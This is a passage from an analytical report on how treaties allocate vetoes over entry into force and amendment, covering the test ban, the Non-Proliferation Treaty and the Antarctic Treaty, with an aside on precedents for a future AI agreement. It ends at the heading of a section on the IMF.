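Egypt, Iran and North Korea are on the list because they had reactors and belonged to the Conference on Disarmament. They were not the rule's main targets, and all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The attempt to avoid naming eight states thus gave a veto to 36 others, including these three, which have not ratified. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century. But removing the three from the list would not bring the treaty into force, and neither would the more moderate Swedish rule, because the treaty also lacks ratification by the United States, China and Russia.

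The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, which left it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority that treaties need. Opponents doubted that other countries could be caught cheating and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

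Several of the listed states that have not ratified the treaty have tied their position to a rival's. Pakistan supported the treaty in the General Assembly but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which other governments took to mean until India signed. Russia told a conference in 1999 that its ratification would depend on progress among the other listed states, and it revoked that ratification in 2023 to match the United States. The list gives all of them a reason to wait, because with nine ratifications missing, a government that wins domestic support and ratifies still does not bring the treaty into force.

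The treaty itself provided for the 1999 conference to address this problem. Three years after the treaty opened for signature, the states that had ratified could meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications. Johnson's *Spotlight on the CTBT* says they could act only by consensus and could not waive the list or penalise a state that stayed out. The prospect of the meeting encouraged some of that year's 25 ratifications. At the conference, Russia and China defended the strict rule, although neither had yet ratified.

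Johnson argues that the negotiators should have set a low threshold for entry into force and relied on pressure to bring in the remaining states. Her best evidence is the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration persuaded a reluctant Senate to approve it in April 1997 by pointing out that it was about to enter into force and that the United States would have no say in running it unless it joined. Senators who oppose the test ban have never faced such a deadline. Still, a treaty in force without the United States, China and Russia would not bind them, and inspectors could not enter their territory. A lower threshold would have helped the treaty's supporters press states to join, but it might not have persuaded these three, which matter most.

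### The dispute over renewed testing

The ban has had considerable effect even though it is not in force. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, and North Korea is the only country to have conducted an acknowledged nuclear test since India and Pakistan did in 1998. President Trump put this restraint in doubt in October 2025, when he wrote that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

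In November 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. The resolution passed a General Assembly committee by 168 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) quotes the American explanation that the United States was not pursuing ratification and so could not support calls for it. Vladimir Putin ordered Russian officials to draft proposals for a possible nuclear test.

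The United States accuses Russia and China of secret nuclear testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In early 2026 it made its most specific allegation, that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told diplomats in October 2026 that the available seismic data were inconclusive. A state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives that was meant to make such tests easier to detect.

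If the treaty were in force, its members could request an on-site inspection at short notice, but at least 30 members of its executive council would have to approve it. China obtained that threshold in the last weeks of the negotiations. For now nobody can request an inspection, and both the state making the accusation and the state denying it are among the nine that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force.

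By late September 2026, the United States had not resumed nuclear explosions, and Trump had not repeated his announcement. The United States has more to lose from a new round of testing than its rivals do, since it carried out over half of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions to date and already has the data. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. In Congress, Representative Dina Titus of Nevada and Senator Ed Markey have introduced bills to prohibit explosive testing, and Titus's would also cut off its funding. In 1992, Hatfield's amendment to a spending bill stopped American tests without any change to a treaty.

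## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a veto over amendment but not over extension

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of its parties as nuclear-weapon states. The others agree never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body with about 180 members, in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. All parties commit to negotiating in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties if North Korea is counted, but the legal status of its 2003 withdrawal is still disputed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

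More than thirty states can each veto an amendment to the treaty. But in 1995 a simple majority of the parties could decide how long the treaty would last, and the nuclear powers' votes counted no more than any other party's.

### Who can veto an amendment

Under Article VIII, reproduced in the International Peace Institute's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a third of the parties can force a conference to consider an amendment, as under the 1963 test ban. To pass, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that is a party and every other party that has a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day the proposal is circulated. These nuclear-weapon states and Board members must then all ratify the amendment, so any one of them can block it at either stage.

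The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No other state can ever meet this criterion, so it works as a closed list. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, unless all the veto holders agreed to change the definition. China and France, two of the five states that meet the definition, gained vetoes when they joined in 1992, without any change to the text.

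The Board's membership, on the other hand, changes every year, and the number of vetoes changes with it. India and Pakistan, which are not parties to the treaty, both sat on the 35-member Board in 2025–26, according to Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025), so 33 states could have vetoed an amendment. Pakistan has since left. The Board's 22 elected members are now all parties. Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026) lists the eleven elected in September 2026, and the IAEA (2025) lists the eleven elected the year before. The Board itself appoints the other thirteen. Assuming that India has kept its appointed seat, 34 states now have a veto: the five nuclear powers and 29 others, including Honduras, Malaysia and Togo. A majority of the 191 parties is 96, so an amendment would need these 34 states and at least 62 more.

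A state that is on the Board when a proposed amendment is circulated keeps its veto until ratification is complete, even if it leaves the Board the following month. The amendment's sponsors could therefore wait for an opposing state's term on the Board to end before submitting their text.

Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Under the UN Charter and the 1963 test ban, by contrast, an amendment binds every party once the required states have ratified. A Board member can therefore avoid new obligations by declining to ratify, and its veto also lets it stop other states from changing the treaty among themselves. If 150 parties wanted stricter inspections and Iran, which is not on the Board, refused to ratify, the old rules would still apply to Iran, but the other parties could adopt the new ones. If Togo, which is on the Board, refused, the old rules would continue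 to apply to everyone.

One reasonable argument for such a veto is that an amendment can harm a state that it does not bind. If some parties released each other from the promise not to build nuclear weapons, their neighbours would be in danger whether or not those neighbours had ratified the amendment. But this doesn't explain why Togo should have a veto in 2026 and lose it in 2027, when its term ends.

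### How the IAEA chooses the most advanced states

The thirteen appointed seats on the IAEA's Board are a working precedent for selecting states by their technical lead, which an AI agreement might want to do. The rule is in Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Each year the outgoing Board appoints the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and other source materials. It then adds the most advanced member from each of the eight regions not represented among the ten, currently three members. The General Conference, where all IAEA members vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Most of them cannot stand again immediately, whereas the Board can reappoint the same thirteen every year.

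Each member of the Board has one vote, and none has a veto over the Board's decisions. An advanced nuclear industry therefore earns a state only a seat, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states holding those seats a veto over its amendment.

The Statute does not say how to measure which states are most advanced, and the members have never agreed on a test. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history drawn from the agency's archives, describes several attempts. In 1969 Belgium wanted to count installed nuclear power capacity and fuel production. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking states by generating capacity alone. A working group in 1988 compared six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, research capability, uranium output and financial contribution, and concluded that it was futile to look for a single deciding factor. An expert group that began work in 1995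 won fairly broad support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. Without weights, the Board cannot compare a state with many reactors and no uranium to one that mines uranium but has few reactors. The Board's chairman proposed using the list as non-binding guidance, as part of a wider package that failed in 1997.

Without a test, states with an appointed seat tend to keep it. The ten that qualified as most advanced in 1957, worldwide or in their region, were Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. According to Mayhew's lists, all ten had appointed seats in 1973, as did West Germany and Italy, after an amendment had made room for more. In 1969 the United States had remarked that the Board had eleven "de facto permanent members". When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the members created an extra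 seat for it, so no state had to give one up. The Board recommended the amendment adding the seat unanimously and without discussion, although its members had been arguing about the elected seats for seven years. China took its seat in 1984, six years before the amendment entered into force.

Political objections have occasionally decided an appointment. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's appointed seat to Egypt rather than South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa had a much larger nuclear industry. But Russia has kept its seat since invading Ukraine. When the Board made its appointments in June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it unacceptable that a state with an appointed seat continued to violate another member's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the decision followed the Statute.

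An amendment that the IAEA's members adopted in 1999 would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, 18 of them appointed. By 2025, 68 members had accepted it, out of the 120 required. The number required was 96 in 2007 and has risen as more states have joined. The amendment also cannot take effect until 90 percent of those voting approve a list that assigns every member to a region. The list is a delicate matter because some regional groups refuse to admit particular states, and twelve members still belong to no group and so cannot stand for election. If the amendment ever takes effect, about eight more states will be able to veto changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

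### Why extension needed only a majority

Article X.2 provided for a conference in 1995, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required a majority of the parties. Neither the nuclear-weapon states nor the members of the IAEA Board had a special vote. The decision would take effect without ratification and bind every party, including those that had opposed it.

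The difference between the two rules goes back to a dispute over how long the treaty should last. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text, and their identical drafts of August 1967 already contained the vetoes over amendment and made the treaty permanent. The permanence alarmed several American allies in Europe that had the industry to build nuclear weapons and faced Soviet ones. They were reluctant to give up the option forever in exchange for a vague promise of disarmament. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for states that had not given notice to leave, so that each party could leave at the end of a term without giving a reason.

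The two superpowers would not go that far, but in January 1968 they offered an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide collectively on extension. The final text also provides for a conference to review the treaty after five years, and every five years after that if a majority wants one. A state can still withdraw on three months' notice, but it must explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The January draft also made amendments binding only on the parties that ratified them, whereas the 1967 version would have bound every party once the required states had ratified.

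The 25-year limit was thus a concession to the states that were giving up nuclear weapons, and a veto for the nuclear powers would have taken away much of its value. Any one of them could have blocked an extension, and perhaps ended everyone else's obligations, while keeping its own arsenal. The superpowers also had little use for such a veto. They wanted the treaty to last, and the risk for them was that other states would vote for a short extension. A veto could have blocked that, but not secured a longer one. An amendment was a greater threat to them because it could change the terms they had written, while an extension would only prolong them.

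The treaty set yet another rule for its entry into force, requiring ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, plus any forty other states. Because the rule did not require ratification by China or France, the treaty could enter into force in 1970, 22 years before either joined.

### The 1995 decision

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, with the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala as president. The treaty then had 178 parties, so a decision needed 90 votes, no matter how many delegations were present.

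The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted the treaty extended indefinitely. Many non-aligned states feared that this would remove the nuclear powers' main incentive to disarm. Article X.2 provides for only one conference to decide on extension, so many lawyers concluded that a treaty extended for a single fixed period would expire at the end of it unless the parties amended the treaty, and any state with a veto could block an amendment.

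By early May the conference had three proposals. Canada proposed indefinite extension and had 103 sponsors, well over the 90 votes needed. Mexico also proposed indefinite extension, but with a list of disarmament measures. Indonesia and about ten other states proposed successive 25-year periods. The parties would hold a conference at the end of each period, and the treaty would continue for another 25 years unless a majority of them decided otherwise. Under this plan no state could have ended the treaty by withholding its consent, but the nuclear powers would have had to defend their record on disarmament before each deadline.

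Canada's proposal already had a majority, but its supporters still had to decide what to offer to avoid a divisive vote. South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons a few years earlier and had influence with both sides, suggested accepting indefinite extension together with a set of principles and a stronger review process. Dhanapala worked out the details with a small group of delegations, and on 11 May the conference adopted the result without a vote. Opponents could let the extension decision pass without endorsing it because it stated that a majority for indefinite extension existed and that, as a legal result, the treaty would continue in force indefinitely. Several of them stated their reservations afterwards.

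The package consisted of three decisions and a resolution. One decision extended the treaty. Another set up a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in the years before each. The third listed principles and objectives, including a test ban treaty by 1996, a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. Russia, Britain and the United States sponsored the resolution, which called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Arab states wanted it because Israel was outside the treaty.

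None of the promises in the package was a legal condition of the extension. If the parties had made the treaty's survival depend on disarmament, they would arguably have been amending it, and any nuclear-weapon state could have blocked the change. The promises have produced little. Governments completed the test ban on time, but it is still not in force. The Conference on Disarmament, the obvious place to negotiate a ban on producing weapons material, remains deadlocked. The Middle East zone does not exist, although a UN conference on it has met six times, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

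Even without a veto, the nuclear-weapon states strongly influenced the outcome. American diplomats had lobbied governments for about two years, and collecting signatures for Canada's text forced each government to take a public position. Many non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, which would have protected them from this pressure, but the delegates never agreed on one. Venezuela's delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, had argued for a limited extension and resigned when his government switched sides, reportedly after American pressure. All five nuclear powers also made concessions in advance, giving new assurances in April about the security of states without nuclear weapons.

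Pressure was only one reason that a majority supported indefinite extension. Most governments that had given up nuclear weapons wanted to be sure that their neighbours would not acquire them. For a state worried about a rival, using a short extension to put pressure on Washington was dangerous, because the rival's promise would expire with the treaty. The same fear weakened the non-aligned states' bargaining position, since few of them could credibly threaten to let the treaty lapse.

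The nuclear powers therefore got the extension they wanted and gave mostly unenforceable promises in return. They also gained a veto over the treaty's duration. The 1995 conference made the only majority decision that Article X.2 allowed, so setting a new end date would now require an amendment, which any of the five could block.

### Changing the treaty's effect without changing its text

The parties have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although parts of it are badly out of date. In Article V, they still promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would prohibit such explosions. Instead of amending Article V, the parties agreed at their 2000 review conference to interpret it in the light of the test ban.

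The treaty's parties have usually made larger changes through other agreements. After inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, the IAEA Board approved a model agreement in 1997, called the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Each state decides whether to conclude one, and 144 now have, according to the James Martin Center. This resembles an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it, but without the 34 vetoes. Exporters of nuclear technology coordinate their own restrictions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states, including those outside the treaty, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

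States dissatisfied with the pace of disarmament negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons. Writing a new treaty, as the test ban negotiators had done, let them avoid the nuclear powers' veto over amendments. The new treaty had 74 ratifications by April 2026, but none came from a state with nuclear weapons, so it does not bind the states that would have to disarm.

### The 2026 Review Conference

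The parties also try to agree at each review conference on a final document that assesses the treaty and sets out next steps. They have failed three times in a row, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York without agreeing on an eight-page text (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four versions (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

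He had removed much of what states objected to. Hours before the talks ended, AFP's *Expectations low for nuclear talks at UN* (2026) reported that the draft no longer accused Iran of breaking its obligations or expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. It also no longer directly called for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. The remaining passage on Iran said only that the country must never develop nuclear weapons, and was still in brackets, meaning states disagreed about it.

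The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's programme that the United States insisted on keeping. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026, which made such a passage hard to agree on. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) nevertheless says that a deal seemed within reach until the very end.

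The failure had nothing to do with the amendment rule. Iran was not on the IAEA Board and could not have vetoed an amendment, yet its objection helped prevent a final document. By custom, review conferences adopt these documents by consensus, which lets any party block one. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, point out that the rules of procedure have explicitly allowed votes on matters of substance since the first review conference in 1975. They think diplomats overvalue consensus documents, which governments often ignore afterwards.

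Delegates have some reason to avoid a vote. A final document has only political force, so a majority that outvoted the United States or Russia on disarmament could not make either comply. But when nobody expects a vote, a state that holds out risks little. In 1995 the opponents of indefinite extension knew they would lose a vote, which gave them a reason to settle for the package. In 2022 Russia had no such reason to compromise when it blocked the final document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its forces occupied.

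A failed review conference doesn't shorten the treaty or release anyone from it, because the 1995 decision made continuation the default. AFP reports that experts expect repeated failures to weaken the treaty's legitimacy and perhaps tempt some states to reconsider their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Under Indonesia's plan, the parties would have had to decide together in 2020 whether to keep the treaty, and a majority could have ended it.

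## The Antarctic Treaty: decisions reserved to states active in research

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country such as Honduras has a veto because it sits on another organisation's board. The Antarctic Treaty ties the power to decide more closely to the activity it governs, scientific research in Antarctica. Twelve states signed the treaty in 1959, and it entered into force in 1961. It prohibits military activity and nuclear explosions south of 60 degrees south latitude and freezes all claims to territory there. Seven of the signatories (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) claim parts of the continent. The United States and Russia recognise none of these claims but reserve the right to make their own.

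The treaty had 58 parties in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026). The 29 consultative parties make decisions by consensus at an annual meeting, so each has a veto. The other 29 can attend but take no part in the decisions.

### Qualifying by research

The twelve signatories are consultative parties permanently, whether or not they still do research. Article IX, in the Umweltbundesamt's *Text of the Antarctic Treaty* (1959), lets a state that joined later take part in decisions only "during such times as" it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial research activity there", such as setting up a scientific station or sending an expedition. *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, explains that the founders assumed they were best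 able to manage the continent because they had already shown a significant interest in it, unlike most of the world.

The rule therefore combines a fixed list of states, like the UN Charter's, with a test of research activity. An original signatory could close its last station and keep its vote. A later member that did the same would lose its vote, at least on the wording of Article IX, but the treaty does not specify who would decide this or how. In practice, the test mainly determines whether a new member gets a vote.

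Seventeen of the current consultative parties have passed that test. According to Ferrada (2026), *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, an applicant today must show substantial research in Antarctica and have joined the 1991 protocol on environmental protection, and every existing consultative party must accept its request. Nobody has defined "substantial" precisely. Guidelines from 2017 set out the procedure and the evidence to submit. Ferrada finds that governments now also consider whether the applicant has a stable national programme, its own transport and equipment, accessible publications and partners abroad.

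Since the first application, from Poland in 1977, the parties have disagreed about whether they are admitting a new member or confirming that a state already qualifies. Britain regarded the process as an admission. The United States argued that a state meeting the criterion already had a right to take part, which the others only acknowledged. According to *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024), the American view prevailed, but on the condition that all the consultative parties agree on the facts. So even if an applicant has a legal right to vote, any one consultative party can stop it from using that right by disputing its research record.

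The stakes are high for the existing members, because each newcomer gains a veto over everything the group decides, including the next application.

### Amending the treaty

Article XII allows the consultative parties to amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement. An amendment enters into force once all of them have ratified it, so at present 29 states have a veto at both stages, and each new consultative party adds another. The remaining parties have no vote on an amendment, but any that has not ratified it within two years of its entry into force counts as having withdrawn from the treaty.

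Under the Antarctic rule, a state without a vote must accept the new terms or leave. This keeps the rules the same for every party, but the treaty may lose some parties. Neither the UN Charter nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats a failure to ratify an amendment as withdrawal.

Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, there has been a second way to amend it. Any consultative party can require a conference of all the parties to review the treaty. An amendment then needs the votes of only a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the consultative parties. If all 58 parties attended, an amendment would need 30 votes, including 15 from the 29 consultative parties.

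The conference vote makes an amendment much easier to adopt, but not to bring into force. All the consultative parties must still ratify it, so a party that loses the vote can block the amendment. If the amendment is not in force two years after the United States, the treaty's official keeper, has sent it to the parties, any party can give notice and leave the treaty two years later. The treaty has no other clause that lets a state withdraw by giving notice. A state that blocks a popular amendment might therefore keep the text unchanged but cause some other parties to withdraw.

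### The mining ban and the year 2048

The consultative parties at first meant to regulate mining in Antarctica rather than ban it. After six years of negotiation, they concluded a convention in Wellington in 1988. It could enter into force only if every state with a territorial claim joined, so any one of them could block it. Australia and France decided against it and pushed for a ban instead, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts. The result was the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which prohibits all mineral resource activity except scientific research. It entered into force in 1998, after all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it. Dodds (2021) describes the negotiations in *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*.

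The ban does not expire, although many people believe it ends in 2048. *The Antarctic Treaty*, by the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of environmental groups, explains that neither the treaty nor the protocol has an end date. The only change in 2048 is that a second procedure for amending the protocol becomes available, and it starts only if a consultative party asks for it. Article 25 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) sets out both procedures.

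| | Ordinary amendment, at any time | Review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A proposal to the consultative parties | A request from one consultative party |
| Votes needed to adopt | All consultative parties | A majority of the protocol's parties, including three quarters of the 26 |
| Ratifications needed | All consultative parties | Three quarters of the consultative parties, including all 26 |

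At a review conference, at least 20 of those 26 states (three quarters, rounded up) would have to vote for a change, so any seven could prevent its adoption. The protocol's environmental committee, which every party may join, had 42 members in 2023. If every party had joined, a majority of the parties would have been 22.

At the ratification stage, only the 26 matter for now, because all of them must ratify and they already exceed three quarters of today's 29 consultative parties, which is 22. The three-quarters rule would require further ratifications only if there were at least 35 consultative parties, when 27 would be needed. Each of the 26 could therefore veto a change made through a review conference, but the three states admitted since (Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic) could not, nor could Canada if it were admitted. The drafters used a criterion to choose the states that decide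 routine business, but fixed the list of states that can block a review conference from lifting the mining ban.

Article 25 also keeps the mining ban in place unless a binding legal regime on mining is in force that includes an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. Any proposal at a review conference to change the ban must include such a regime. The regime must also protect the interests of both the states that claim territory and those that reject the claims.

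States that want to mine have one way to escape the ban. If a review conference adopts a change to the ban and the change has not entered into force within three years, any party can give notice of withdrawal from the protocol, which takes effect two years later. For example, if a conference adopted a mining regime in 2049 and one of the 26 refused to ratify it, other parties could give notice from 2052 and leave from 2054.

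The right to withdraw weakens the veto of a state acting alone. Suppose that 25 of the 26 states want regulated mining and the last one refuses to ratify. Its refusal keeps the ban in the text, but the others may then leave and mine without being bound by the ban or the protocol's other environmental rules. The last state might therefore prefer to ratify a regime it dislikes. A group of seven is in a much stronger position because it can block the change at the conference, and no state gains the right to withdraw unless a change is adopted.

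The consultative parties have repeatedly confirmed the mining ban. In 2016 all 29 agreed to a resolution, proposed by the United States, that declared their "firm commitment" to it. Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016) reports that they were partly responding to inaccurate press stories about 2048. They repeated the commitment in a declaration at Helsinki in 2023. Neither text is legally binding, and Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* objects that officials who celebrate the ban tend not to mention that it can be reviewed. Because of this shared commitment, no determined opponent of the ban has yet tested the amendment rule. A government that wanted to lift the ban would need the consent of all 29 consultative parties before 2048, and of all 26 of the original group afterwards, so any party whose consent is required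 could keep the ban in place by refusing.

### Measures that lapse or stall

Consensus has the opposite effect on a protection with an end date, because any member can block its renewal. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, manages fishing in the Southern Ocean, also by consensus. One of its measures spread out the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that the region's whales, seals and penguins eat, so that boats would not exhaust a single area. The measure was due to expire in 2024, and it lapsed because China and Russia did not agree to renew it (Hong 2025, *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates*). The following year, several governments expressed concern that this had led to the highest krill catch in the region for decades (Daily Maverick 2026).

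New protections also stall. Most governments want to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species because the sea ice it breeds on is disappearing. According to the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Final Report* of 2023, China objected that the available evidence did not support a listing, and that the meeting could manage only human activity in Antarctica, not changes in the climate. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classed the species as near threatened at the time, but declared it endangered in April 2026, according to GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*. At the meeting in Hiroshima the next month, an overwhelming majority supported the listing, but China and Russia opposed it and it failed again. The new classification weakens the objection about evidence, but not the argument that protecting the birds from tourists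 and research stations will not preserve the ice.

A measure can also stall after everyone has agreed to it. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex to the Madrid Protocol on who pays when an operator fails to respond to an environmental emergency. It could take effect only after every state that was a consultative party at the time had approved it. According to Bloom's *The Continuing Value of Consensus-Based Decision-Making in the Antarctic Treaty System*, nine countries, including the United States, had still not done so in 2024. At Hiroshima, Japan was still urging governments to approve it.

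The protocol has a remedy for this kind of delay, but it covers only changes to existing annexes, such as the one on environmental impact assessment. A change to that annex normally takes effect one year after the meeting that adopted it, unless a consultative party gives notice that it needs more time or cannot approve. Every consultative party keeps its veto but has to use it openly. If the same rule had applied to the liability annex, the nine governments could have held it up only by giving such notice within a year.

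The parties do agree on more routine matters. In 2023 they adopted 18 measures on protected areas. One created a new area in East Antarctica, though only after its sponsors had replaced no-entry zones with restricted-access zones. The Hiroshima meeting created two more protected areas and revised the management plans for thirteen others. The parties have so far produced only guidelines and further talks on tourism, which brought almost 105,000 visitors in the 2022–23 season.

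### Canada, Belarus and Türkiye

Belarus applied to become a consultative party in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Belarus has a seasonal research station and sends regular expeditions, while Canada has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure. Belarus might seem the stronger candidate, because Article IX gives a station and an expedition as its two examples of substantial research activity.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made Belarus's application much harder, since Belarus supported Russia and Ukraine is a consultative party. After the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, Ukraine's national Antarctic centre, NASC, openly said that Ukraine had blocked the application because of that support and because Belarus cooperated on Antarctic research with institutions in occupied Crimea. Russia and China questioned whether Canada, which had also applied, did enough research in Antarctica.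 Ferrada concludes that the two applications became linked, and that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

According to the official report from Kochi, many parties cited "current political circumstances" as a reason for refusing Belarus, and others doubted the quality of its science. Russia and China had wanted politics kept out, but they could not have vetoed the wording on their own because a majority can adopt a meeting's report. Some parties objected that Canada had reported few activities on the continent.

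These objections rest on different readings of "substantial research activity there". Canada's application is open to objection if the phrase means presence in Antarctica, and Belarus's is if it means good published work, which the 2017 guidelines also count. Because the criterion is undefined, a government that opposes an applicant for political reasons can usually find a scientific reason as well. Diplomatic Courier goes further and treats the official reasons as little more than excuses, with Ukraine as the real cause. That probably overstates the case against Canada's critics, because it is unclear whether the treaty allows a state to qualify without its own base.

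Shibata is more worried about the political reason for refusing Belarus, since Article IX mentions only research. Ukraine and some European governments tried to justify the refusal under Article X, which requires the parties to try to prevent activity in Antarctica that is contrary to the treaty's principles. The treaty's preamble refers to the UN Charter, which prohibits aggression. Shibata considers this reasoning extremely tenuous, and fears that it would let any consultative party reject an applicant accused of violating the Charter in other ways, for instance on human rights. He suggests limiting the precedent to applicants that actively help one consultative party attack another. He also finds it unfair to hold applicants to a standard that isn't applied to existing members. Russia, which launched the invasion, keeps the Soviet Union's permanent place among the twelve signatories.

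The 2025 meeting in Milan did not settle either application, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025). By May 2026, when the parties met in Hiroshima, Türkiye had applied too. Japan, as host, encouraged the others to judge each applicant separately, and the formal discussion was mostly about science. Russia again questioned Canada's record. Belarus faced doubts about how accessible its results were and how much it worked with countries other than Russia. Canada and Türkiye had strong support, but none of the three gained consensus, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) confirms. Colombia's request was postponed for procedural reasons. The parties expect to return to all four at their next meeting, in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

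### Whether to keep consensus

Bloom, who used to lead the American delegation, shares much of the frustration with these meetings but would keep the rule. States that claim part of Antarctica do not want to be outvoted on territory they consider their own, while states that reject the claims fear measures that might strengthen them. Countries with large research programmes want protection from rules that could disrupt their stations. The veto reassures all of these states, and they are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted. Bloom fears that if states began losing votes on matters they cared about, they might question whether the basic commitments, such as keeping the continent free of military bases, were still worth keeping.

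The argument is plausible but hard to test. The ban on military activity and the freeze on territorial claims are in the treaty itself and continue without any new decision, so a majority vote on penguins or tourism would not affect them. But a state that lost such votes might gradually stop supporting the treaty, and nobody knows how many losses that would take. Bloom claims only that the rule has "at the very least, not undermined" peace and cooperation in Antarctica.

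Hong observes that, under consensus, declarations and voluntary guidelines pass fairly easily but binding obligations regularly fail. The 2023 declaration on climate change, for instance, committed no government to anything specific. ASOC's *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026) called the pace of decisions dangerously slow in view of the scientific warnings. The main counterexample is a marine protected area of 1.55 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, which the fisheries commission agreed to in 2016. New Zealand and the United States had spent five years persuading other governments, with repeated visits to their capitals. The commission has not created another marine protected area since.

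China and Russia account for most of the recent vetoes, but other states use the rule too. During Donald Trump's first term, American delegates opposed references to climate change. They never had to force a vote, because the other delegations knew the United States could block any text.

One proposed reform would let a decision pass if only one state objected. This would not have been enough in recent disputes, since two states oppose protecting the emperor penguin, and China and Russia have both resisted more marine protected areas. The parties could change the consensus rule only by consensus, and Bloom saw no active interest among governments in trying. For now, a government can act within its own jurisdiction, as the United States did in 2022 when it protected the emperor penguin under its own law. Several states could also jointly promise not to fish in an area that the commission has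 failed to protect, although boats from other countries could still fish there.

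## The International Monetary Fund: an 85 percent threshold and the United States share

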